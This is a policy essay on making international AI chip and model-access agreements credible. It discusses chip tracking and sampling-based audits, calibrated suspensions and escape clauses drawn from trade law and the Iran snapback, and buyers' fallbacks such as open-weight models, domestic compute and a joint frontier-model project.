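American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text and objects that one permitted method, periodic audits, gives smugglers time to prepare. Rehman is a blogger with no legal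 training, but the bill's wording supports the objection because "periodic" audits need not be unannounced.

The bill lets Commerce choose the method, and the options include audits and timed location signals. The duty that Rehman quotes is to verify, not to disable. It refers to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, which suggests tools like Fleet Intelligence rather than licences that no AI chip yet supports.

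Industry has disagreed about what is feasible, at least in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not comment. But two weeks later Nvidia announced that it would make location checks compulsory for some customers, which suggests that he was broadly right.

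Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed a group of chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The defence bill was not yet law on 4 December.

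If it passes, a buyer state can no longer bargain with the US government over whether its chips carry some form of verification, but it can still bargain over who receives the data and how they may use it. A clause that limits location reports to proving diversion, and forbids using them to interrupt service without a joint finding, would barely constrain an honest supplier.

### When the Pentagon was the buyer

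The US government has raised a similar objection as a customer. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

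The September ruling is contested. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the September ruling still stood. The September ruling concerns an American company and its own government, so it does not bind anyone in a deal between states.

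The reasoning is still awkward for Washington as a supplier. If a company's ability to change a model is a risk to the American military, a foreign government can say the same of American firmware that it cannot read and an American agency that can withhold its renewal. Anthropic's wish to restrict some uses was not a sign of bad faith, and neither is a supplier state's wish to stop diversion. In both cases the customer objects to a power that the supplier might have good reasons to use. Drafters can apply the rule for firmware updates to models too. The buyer runs a fixed version on its own machines, new versions take effect only with its consent, and the contract lists the forbidden uses in advance and specifies who decides whether one has occurred.

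## Detecting a breach, suspending the deal and restoring it

Penalties, deposits and chip licences all depend on someone establishing that a party has broken the agreement. A buyer notices at once when deliveries stop, but a supplier may not learn for a year, if at all, that chips have been diverted.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by the problem each would solve. Preventing escape means ensuring that chips in monitored data centres do no forbidden work. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips outside monitored sites.

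They expect inspectors to fail first at finding hidden capacity, as smaller amounts of compute become enough to break an agreement. Inspectors who control a site can cut its power if all else fails, but they have to find a hidden site first, and small sites look like ordinary buildings. New chips are fairly easy to track because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

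A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, it can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. That figure rests on one public study, in which a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a state trying to hide a site could conceal one that draws more than 10 megawatts.

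Sales records and company documents show more about who owns chips than about where they are. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but located the data centres for only 15% of the total. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

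A supplier in a compute deal knows how many chips it delivered and can list their serial numbers, which gives it an initial advantage in detecting a breach. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They also expect tracking chips to work better than hunting for secret data centres.

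Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 200 of the 35,000 chips in a delivery have disappeared and inspectors ask to see 500 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have about a 94% chance of finding at least one missing. Finding the stolen chips by satellite would be much harder. At the ratio of power to processors that Humain plans in Saudi Arabia, even 3,500 missing chips, a tenth of the delivery, would draw only about 11 megawatts. A thief who split them between four buildings would keep each building's power draw far below the level that satellites detect reliably.

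Counting chips, like checking their location, does not show who is using them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to share AI chips, provided the sender can tolerate the remaining risk of misuse.

### Responding to a doubtful alarm

Searches for hidden sites produce many false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres drawing more than 0.1 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged only 1% of them, a search for one hidden site would turn up at least 100 innocent ones.

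Counting chips produces fewer false alarms, but it still produces some. Suppose inspectors visit the buyer once a year. If the buyer is honest, they still find chips missing one year in ten, perhaps because some are away for repair. If it has diverted a small share of its chips, for a gain of 1, they raise an alarm nine times in ten. If it has diverted most of them, for the gain of 3 used earlier, they always detect it, and the deal ends for good.

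If a supplier ended the deal after every alarm, an honest buyer would expect a one-in-ten chance of losing it each year. The future of the deal would then be worth 2.57 to the buyer, the same as with a supplier that breaks the deal one year in ten. Since the buyer could gain 3 from wholesale diversion, ending the deal after every alarm would give even an honest buyer a reason to cheat.

| Response to an alarm | Expected extra loss from a small diversion | Value of the future to an honest buyer |
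|---|---|---|
| One-year suspension | 0.59 | 3.63 |
| Two-year suspension | 1.01 | 3.37 |
| Permanent end | 2.29 | 2.57 |

A two-year suspension works best here. It costs the buyer about 1.26 in today's money. A small diversion raises the chance of an alarm from 10% to 90%, so the buyer should expect to lose an extra 80% of 1.26, or 1.01, which is just more than the gain of 1. The future is still worth 3.37 to the buyer, above the 3 needed to deter wholesale diversion. A one-year suspension would not deter small diversions, and one of five years or more would make the future worth less than 3.

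Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out this logic for cartels in 1984. Members see the market price fall but cannot tell whether another member has cheated or demand is weak. In their model, a low price sets off a price war of limited length, after which the members cooperate again. The price war has to happen even if everyone suspects that nobody cheated, because members could otherwise cheat without consequence. Likewise, the supplier has to impose the suspension even when it suspects a clerical error.

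A second inspection can reduce the number of honest buyers hurt by false alarms. If the supplier suspends deliveries only when two independent inspections both find chips missing, the false alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the chance of catching a small diversion falls only from 90% to 81%. The gap between the two rates stays at 80 percentage points, so a two-year suspension still deters diversion, and the future is worth 3.93 to an honest buyer. The inspections must not share a source of error, so the second team should make its own count without using the first team's records.

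### Retaliation with permission

Trade law has the most developed rules for a measured response between states. *The Credibility Imperative* (Nzelibe, 2005) describes how the WTO handles a breach. A panel that finds a breach recommends that the offending government change its policy. If the government doesn't do so within a reasonable period, it has to negotiate compensation with the injured member. If the talks fail, the injured member may ask permission to withdraw trade concessions equivalent to the harm, but only until the offender complies.

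Retaliation raises prices for consumers in the country that retaliates, and many economists consider it perverse. Nzelibe defends it as a way to make the offender's exporters lobby against the breach. Firms in the injured country that compete with imports also gain from retaliation, which makes the threat easier to believe. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on steel. After the European Union won its case, it prepared duties on $2.2 billion of American goods, including products from politically important states, such as Florida oranges. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003, before the duties took effect.

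This sequence has three weaknesses for a compute deal. The steel tariffs lasted more than 20 months, and nobody compensated European producers for them, because WTO remedies generally look forward. Suppose the notional buyer could withdraw benefits worth 1 a year to the supplier for as long as a breach lasts. If retaliation began a year after the breach, the threatened loss would be worth 4 to the supplier, more than the 3 needed to deter it from breaking the deal in a shock year. If a legal case delayed retaliation until the third year, the threatened loss would be worth only 2.56.

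Small states also have little to withdraw. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling and asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it only $21 million, by suspending American intellectual property rights. It received formal permission in 2013 and did not use it in the following decade. Nzelibe thinks that a state that would be hurt by its own retaliation can still bluff, because others cannot be sure how much it would suffer. But if others harm it for years and it does nothing, they learn that its threats are empty. This gives a small buyer of chips another reason to prefer a forfeitable bond.

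The third weakness is that one member can stop the whole process. WTO members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the loser cannot veto it. But appointing judges to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, still needs everyone's consent. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. A government that loses can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The United States did this after panels rejected its claim that national security justified its 2018 steel tariffs.

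On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed filling the Appellate Body vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argues that the judges invented obligations to which members had never agreed, and lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Members are discussing whether to make panel rulings final, but Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) rates the prospects of agreement on reform as poor so far. Some members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves. In 2021 the European Union changed its law so that, when the other side blocks a case by appealing, it can retaliate without the WTO permission that was meant to keep retaliation proportionate.

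A compute agreement can avoid this deadlock by naming panel members and their replacements at signing, and by letting an outside official, such as the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, fill any empty seat. Washington's complaint still matters, because a government that fears a panel will invent new duties may not sign. The panel should therefore decide only narrow questions, such as whether deliveries stopped and whether the buyer caused the stoppage.

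### Paying for a temporary exit

A supplier in a real emergency may stop deliveries whatever the penalty. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that governments that cannot predict the political pressures they will face do better with an escape clause, which lets a party suspend its obligations temporarily. Without one, they may refuse to sign, promise very little or break the deal under pressure. Using the clause has to carry a penalty, so that a government does so only when the pressure is unusually strong and nobody has to judge whether the emergency is real.

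In the notional deal, suppose the supplier may keep one year's chips if it pays a fee, after which deliveries resume. Keeping the chips would gain it 3 in a calm year and 7 in a shock year, so a fee above 3 deters it in calm years. In a shock year, it would rather pay a fee below 4 than break the deal outright, because breaking the deal would lose it future benefits worth at least 4. Any fee between 3 and 4 therefore leads it to deliver in calm years and, in a shock, to pause deliveries and then resume them.

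| Agreement | What the supplier does in a shock year | Value of the future to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| No exit and no pledge | Ends the deal for good | 2.57 |
| No exit, pledge of 3 | Delivers, unless it would gain more than 7 by breaking the deal | 4, if no shock is that large |
| Exit for a fee of 3.5, of which the buyer gets 1 | Pauses for a year and returns | 4 |

The last two rows differ more clearly when the shock is larger. If the supplier could gain 20, it would give up a pledge of 3 and break the deal for good. With the escape clause, it would pay a fee of 3.5, take the 20 and return the next year. The buyer should receive only about 1 of that fee, enough to make up for the lost year without giving the buyer a reason to provoke a pause. The rest could go to a neutral fund.

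Henrik Horn, Giovanni Maggi and Robert Staiger gave another reason for flexibility in *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (2010). Each additional policy or contingency takes time to negotiate, so the best agreement leaves some out. It can set terms that stay the same when circumstances change, or leave some policies to each government's discretion. WTO tariff commitments do both, because members promise a fixed ceiling but may charge less. A chip agreement could similarly promise a minimum number of chips a year and leave the rest open. It could also set one fee for any interruption instead of listing the wars, shortages and security scares that would excuse one.

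An erratic supplier might use the exit clause constantly, because the fee, like any penalty, deters only officials who weigh it and bear its cost. In the notional deal, if the supplier used the clause one year in four and the whole fee went to the fund, the buyer's future would be worth 3. If the supplier used it more often, the buyer would do better by diverting its chips. Paying the buyer 1 each time would restore the value on paper, but the buyer would still get no chips in those years.

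Raising the fee for each repeated pause has a limit. A calculating supplier facing a fee of 7 for its second pause would rather end the deal at a cost of 4, unless ending it would also forfeit a pledge of at least 3. The WTO's safeguard rules set a time limit instead. They let a member restrict a sudden surge of imports for four years, or eight with an extension, and then make it wait before restricting the same product again. A compute agreement could allow 60 days of suspension in any three years, after which some right passes to the buyer automatically, as control passes to investors in the venture capital contracts described earlier. This limits how long the buyer has to wait, though it does not make an erratic supplier deliver.

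An exit fee also fails if a party can suspend the deal some other way without paying. Governments have used anti-dumping duties, which they impose on imports they consider unfairly cheap, far more often than safeguards, partly because they owe no compensation for anti-dumping duties. In a chip deal, a general exception for national security would let the supplier suspend without paying. A great power probably won't give up that exception, but drafters can make the fee payable whatever the reason for the suspension. The supplier could then still suspend the deal, and the buyer would not have to prove bad faith to be paid.

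### Sanctions that return by default

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the United Nations lifted sanctions. The Western powers worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions in the Security Council. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore included a snapback, a rule that automatically restores earlier penalties unless the parties agree otherwise (UN News, 2025).

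1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. The draft passes only with at least nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, as RFE/RL (2025), an American-funded broadcaster, notes.
4. If the draft fails, the old sanctions return when the 30 days are over.

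A single veto can normally stop the UN Security Council from imposing sanctions. Under the Iran nuclear deal, the Council instead voted on whether to keep sanctions lifted, so Britain, France or the United States could bring them back with a veto. The WTO's rule for adopting panel rulings reverses the vote in a similar way.

The procedure could punish Iran but not the United States. In May 2018 President Trump left the deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran within its limits. The deal allowed Iran to respond by reducing its compliance, which Iran began to do in 2019, but it had no means of restoring the trade Iran had lost. American sanctions had already cut off most of the deal's economic benefit, so the threat of UN sanctions had less effect on Iran. In August 2020 the United States tried to use the snapback, arguing that the resolution still listed it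 as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, and the Council took no action.

Five years later, three European states used it successfully. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Council of violations they called "clear and deliberate", according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, explained its uranium stockpile and returned to negotiations. On 19 September a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's terms for six months then failed by the same margin, and the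 sanctions returned at the end of the month.

The two sides disputed whether the Europeans had followed the rules. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported the objection that they had bypassed a 35-day dispute procedure, which had to fail first. Britain replied that the resolution required only a participant's notification. The Europeans had also opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, without result. The reversed vote kept Russia and China from vetoing the restored sanctions, but it could not make them enforce the sanctions, which they refused to recognise.

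The timing was partly due to the deal's expiry date. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, and the procedure took 30 days, so a notification after 18 September would have come too late. The Europeans had to use the power within weeks or lose it, which put them in a poor position to negotiate. The snapback also restored measures from six earlier resolutions all at once, so it was no use against a small violation.

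A buyer of chips could also use a reversed default. If it has promised to exclude a rival supplier's equipment, the agreement could let that promise lapse after 30 days without deliveries unless the buyer chooses to continue it. The supplier then could not keep the benefit of the promise while withholding chips. The agreement should also say that a party that has itself stopped performing cannot trigger a penalty against the other, which would have settled the American claim of 2020. Above all, the right to trigger a penalty should last as long as either side still has obligations.

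### Start and expiry conditions in the EU-US tariff deal

The European Union has tried to attach conditions to its side of a deal with an unpredictable partner. In July 2025 the United States agreed to cap most tariffs on European goods at 15%, and the EU agreed to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. The European Parliament had to approve the EU's tariff cuts. It postponed its committee vote in January 2026, after American trade threats over Greenland, and again in February, after the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, according to the European Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing*.

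In its March vote, the European Parliament added a "sunrise" clause, so that the European tariff cuts would start only once the United States kept its own promises, and a "sunset" clause, so that they would expire. The final regulation, *Adjustment of customs duties on the imports of certain goods* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), kept only some of these provisions.

| | Parliament's position, as described in the European Parliament's *Adjustment of customs duties and opening of tariff quotas* (2026) | Final text of 25 June 2026 |
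|---|---|---|
| Start | Only if the United States keeps its commitments, including a 15% limit on products with less than 50% steel and aluminium | The day after publication, with no condition |
| Expiry | 31 March 2028 | 31 December 2029, unless renewed |
| Steel and aluminium | Part of the start condition | The Commission may suspend its cuts on these metals if American tariffs on products made with them are still above 15% on 31 December 2026 |
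| Other grounds for suspension | Tariffs above 15%, discrimination, or threats to security or territorial integrity | Failure to implement the deal, disruption of trade, signs that either will happen, or a change of objective circumstances |

Dropping the sunrise clause meant the EU moved first and had to rely on its power to take the cuts back. This is less risky for the EU than it would be for a chip supplier, because a government can restore a tariff in a day but cannot recall a chip. Unlike Parliament's date, the later expiry date falls almost a year after the next American president takes office, so the EU will be able to see how the new government behaves before it decides whether to renew.

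The European text defines the procedure for suspension more carefully than the grounds for it. The Commission must examine substantiated information first, consult a committee of member states, and lift the suspension once the cause is gone. One ground, "a change of objective circumstances", is nearly as vague as the wording in Lutnick's June letter, which lets Commerce act "should circumstances change". But unlike the European text, Lutnick's letter doesn't limit how Commerce may use that ground or how long a suspension may last.

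These rules will soon face their first test. NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the White House proposed a 15% tariff on European goods after an investigation into "excess manufacturing capacity". The agreed 15% was an all-inclusive ceiling, so whether the proposal breaks the deal depends on whether the new tariff replaces existing duties or adds to them. On 1 December, a month before the regulation's deadline, duties on steel and aluminium stood at up to 50%, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026).

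The EU also has a package of suspended retaliatory tariffs. In July 2026 it extended their suspension without an end date, according to the European Commission's *EU extends suspension of EU rebalancing measures against the United States* (2026). This avoids the kind of deadline that rushed the Europeans over Iran. But the tariffs return only if the Commission acts, so Washington may doubt that they ever will. Under the steel clause, too, the Commission "may" suspend the cuts on 31 December but does not have to. A true snapback would have suspended them automatically unless the member states voted to keep them.

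### The June suspension under different rules

The June 2026 order took effect within hours, with no stated reasons or end date. An allied government with an access agreement could have asked for notice, reasons, a wind-down period and a rule for restoring access, but some of these would have helped more than others.

Arms control treaties often require months of notice before a party withdraws. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. An official who fears an imminent attack won't wait that long, so an agreement should let the supplier block the dangerous function at once but require, say, 72 hours' notice before it cuts off anything else. Under that rule, Anthropic could have refused requests for security-related code in June while translation and office work continued. Three days might also have been enough to identify American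 companies from their contracts, though probably not individual users. The agreement should also prevent a party from saving up days of notice by suspending a withdrawal and resuming it later. North Korea gave three months' notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

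If the government had been required to state its reasons within 48 hours, its concern could have been compared with Anthropic's finding that weaker models could produce the same exploit. Commerce could fairly object that publishing the details of a jailbreak would help attackers, so the reasons might go only to a few cleared officials from the allied government. Even from a one-line public reason, customers would have learned whether they were waiting for a software fix or a change of policy, which call for different preparations.

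A wind-down period would have helped essential services most. If the agreement had let listed hospitals and emergency services keep access for 30 days after any suspension, they would have kept it throughout the June suspension, which lasted 18 days. The drawback is that, for a month, those users could still use a model the supplier considers dangerous. The supplier can reduce that risk by approving the list in advance and logging how those users work with the model.

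A restoration rule would have shortened the suspension only a little. If the order had lapsed after 14 days without a new statement of reasons, access could have returned on 26 June instead of 1 July. The rule would have had more effect on the bargaining. To get access restored, Anthropic made commitments that went well beyond fixing one jailbreak. If the agreement had said that access returns once a new filter passes a named test, Commerce would have had less room to ask for anything else.

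In the notional deal, an 18-day interruption costs the buyer about $49 million. If the buyer believes there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the supplier will end the deal for good, the deal's future value to it falls from $4 billion to $2.57 billion, a loss of $1.43 billion. Most of the harm therefore comes from not knowing whether access will return, so a credible restoration rule reduces the harm even if the interruption lasts just as long.

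Commerce could ignore these rules as easily as it wrote the letter, so they need a deposit or another pledge behind them. They do make a breach easy to certify, because the holder of a deposit can check whether a statement of reasons arrived by 14 June, though it cannot judge whether a model is dangerous.

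## Second suppliers, own capacity and buyer coalitions

Notice periods and restoration rules help a buyer only if the supplier follows them. A buyer that doubts the supplier will do so can look for another source of chips or models. In economics, a party's outside option is whatever it can get if an agreement ends. A good outside option makes a cut-off less damaging and helps the buyer refuse bad terms, but it also leaves the buyer with less to lose by cheating.

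### Less to fear and less to lose

*Reciprocal Exchange* (Kranton, 1996) models pairs of people who supply each other over time, with no court to make either return a favour. A person who stops supplying loses the partner and has to use the open market, where it takes time to find someone to trade with. When more people use that market, the search is quicker and the punishment milder. Kranton proved that a larger market reduces how much partners will do for each other, and so the value of the relationship. If people want many different goods, a large enough market can end such exchange, even when everyone would be better off continuing it. One of Kranton's examples is the !Kung of southern Africa, who gave up reciprocal exchange when they encountered Botswana's market economy, partly because the market offered new goods.

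Suppose the buyer in the notional deal finds a second supplier that would give it half as much benefit, or 0.5 a year. If the deal ended, the buyer would then lose only 0.5 a year, worth 2 instead of 4. A cut-off would do it half as much harm, but it would also have a reason to divert chips, since it would gain 3 by doing so and lose only 2.

| Yearly benefit of the alternative | What the buyer loses if the deal ends | Pledge needed to stop it diverting chips |
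|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | None |
| 0.25 | 3 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 |

A buyer with an alternative can also ask for better terms. The two sides originally gained 2 a year together. If the buyer could get 0.5 elsewhere, the deal would add only 1.5, and an even split would give each side 0.75 more than it could get without the other. The buyer's gain would rise from 1 to 1.25, while the supplier's would fall from 1 to 0.75. Each would then have 3 to lose, just enough to keep it honest in a calm year. If the buyer's alternative were worth more than 0.5, both would cheat.

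The alternative does protect the buyer from hold-up. A supplier that threatens to end the deal can demand at most what the buyer would lose by refusing, and the alternative reduces that loss from 4 to 2.

Drafters can protect the buyer without weakening the deal by granting the fallback only when the supplier is at fault. A buyer that expects the supplier to break the deal one year in ten has a future under the deal worth 2.57, which is too little to stop it from cheating. If a break by the supplier entitled the buyer to a fallback worth 0.3 a year, that future would be worth 3 and the buyer would comply. If the buyer could use the same fallback after cheating, it would have only 1.8 to lose and would cheat. A third party that holds a compute reserve can exclude buyers that broke the deal, but a published model can't be withheld from them because anyone can download it.

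### Dearer, scarcer or gone

In his February 2026 essay *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advised middle powers to import frontier AI instead of building it. He sorted the risks of importing into three levels and has proposed different remedies for different failures of supply.

| Risk | Leicht's comparison | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer raises prices or sells a weaker version | A predatory software company | Data centres and software that can switch between developers' models |
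| The exporter rations computing time | OPEC, the oil producers' group | Several developers and host countries, plus some compute at home |
| The exporter cuts off access | Russia | Secure domestic systems for national security, and a weaker developer in an allied country as a fallback |

Rationing is hard to guard against because nobody can store AI services for later use, and an exporter can blame a shortage that no contract covers. The exporter may even have a good reason to ration, such as needing the chips to train its next model. A full cut-off is worse, but Leicht thinks no country can insure against it completely, because running a whole economy on domestic models and chips would cost too much in normal times.

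For this reason, Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with developers that cover both government use and the terms offered to domestic companies. Ordinary subscriptions leave a young developer free to change its prices and products at any time. He also warns against forcing firms to use a weaker national model to keep its developer in business, because those firms would compete with foreign rivals using better models.

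Buyers need to know which risk a second contract covers. The June 2026 order covered only two Anthropic models, so a customer that also had an account with another American developer could have moved its work there. That account would have given no protection against an order covering every American frontier model.

### What buyers can use today

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, are the cheapest fallback. According to Epoch AI, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. The gap on Epoch's capabilities index averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

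Other measures show a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) put the delay in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public scores may therefore overstate open models' abilities.

For much everyday work, a lag of a few months may not matter. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and office tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. A government would lose little by switching if it used a frontier model mainly for translation and paperwork, but much more if it used the model to find flaws in its own networks before attackers did.

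Open-weight models therefore make model access deals less valuable, because a buyer who is cut off loses only the uses that need a frontier model. They make chip deals more valuable, because buyers need somewhere to run the models. A buyer with both chips and a downloaded model can keep working through a cut-off, but has no promise of the next version. Leicht points out that Chinese developers could stop publishing weights once foreign users depended on them.

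China is a much weaker second source of chips than of models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it produced only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will manage 1–2% in 2026. They also think China has enough land and power to run every chip it can make, so it has little reason to export many. A buyer that does get Chinese hardware may have to give up American chips for it, a choice G42 has already faced.

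Domestic compute takes years to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from a project's approval to its first running chips at 22 months in the UAE (excluding any delay from the Iran war), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A country that starts building after a cut-off will lack service for most of that time. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres appear to have less combined computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. The European Union has promised up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but construction had not begun by June 2026.

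Hosting a data centre also gives a country some bargaining power, even if a foreign company runs it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could do real harm by threatening to take it offline, much as oil producers do. The host would have to break its own agreements with the data centre's owner and customers to carry out the threat.

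### A frontier model for half a trillion dollars

Leicht became much more doubtful about relying on imports after the June suspension. In *The Moonshot* (2026), he argued that if frontier AI decides economic and military strength, and Washington can switch it off as a side effect of domestic policy, a country that wants certainty has to own a frontier model. Because no middle power could pay for one alone, he proposed a joint project led by the EU, Canada and Australia, which he estimated would cost about $500 billion over four years. He doubted that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security.

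| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit opposition at home, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American companies | 65 |
| Teams and technology bought from existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and power grids | 13 |
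| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says the figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot, but thinks their order of magnitude is right. He told Reed (2026) on 19 June that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion, which would bring the total close to $600 billion by December.

Members would commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a form they could not take back if they left. Washington would have good reason to tempt members away one at a time, perhaps with data centres and exemptions from export controls, and members would be harder to tempt if leaving meant losing their contributions.

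Leicht himself doubts that the project will happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a venture with no clear customers, while voters might dislike AI more each year. The project would also depend on the United States for chips and, at first, for the coding agents that do much of the work in a modern AI laboratory. A government that blocked foreigners from using Fable 5 would have little reason to help them build their own version. It could also retaliate in other areas, such as by imposing tariffs or withholding intelligence.

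Leicht proposes that the members secure their supply of chips by threatening to withhold machines, materials and memory that American chip companies need. The threat would give Nvidia a reason to lobby for the project. But the members would be using their best bargaining power to get the right to buy components, and could no longer use it to secure access to American models.

Timing makes the plan riskier. Leicht thinks a frontier model might be ready about two years after launch. Suppose a buyer in the notional deal announces that it will need no supplier after that. The supplier then has only two more years of gains to lose, worth 1.44, which is too little to deter it from breaking the deal even in a calm year. The buyer would be most likely to lose supply before it had a replacement. Leicht's project would keep buying American chips, so Nvidia would still have a reason to sell to it, but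 American model developers would not.

Leicht thinks a smaller version would not do the same job. In February he recommended maintaining a developer a few months behind the frontier as a fallback for allies. In June he argued that such a developer helps little if Washington locks the frontier away, because the developer learns partly by studying more advanced models. If Washington keeps the frontier open, he argued, buyers can import instead. His June argument seems too strict, since a government that loses access overnight would still prefer an older model to none, and the evidence on open-weight models suggests that an older model can do a lot.

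Brookings expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to pass $700 billion in 2026. Leicht's project would spend an average of $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of that. He replies that, unlike those companies, it would not have to serve billions of customers. The more hopeful memo from Uppsala University suggests starting with a few countries and expanding later, and notes that free movement and joint research funding already make pooling easier in Europe. These arrangements help with talent and money, but they do not supply chips.

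### Bargaining as a group

Buyers could also negotiate with the supplier together. Kranton notes that a party that breaks an agreement loses more when its other partners punish it too. In a shock year the notional supplier gains 7 by breaking its deal and loses 4. If two such buyers agree that both will leave if it breaks its deal with either, it would lose 8 by breaking one deal, more than the 7 it would gain, so it delivers.

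This works only if the shock concerns one buyer. If the supplier wants to cut off both, it gains 14 and still loses 8. The June 2026 order applied worldwide, so a group of buyers would have faced this case. The group's threat is also hard to believe, because the second buyer would have to give up a deal worth 4 because the first was harmed. The supplier can offer the second buyer an exemption, as Washington did with its trusted partners in June.

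*The Future's Not Set*, blogger guywj's reply to Leicht, argues that middle powers should try negotiating together before spending $500 billion on a joint model project. They could pool their control over supplies that American AI companies need, including South Korean memory chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. So far, ASML's position has brought the Netherlands more American pressure and almost no concessions, because Washington can retaliate over defence, finance and trade. The reply concedes that allies might desert the coalition one by one. But the joint model project could fail for the same reason, and a failed negotiation would cost far less.

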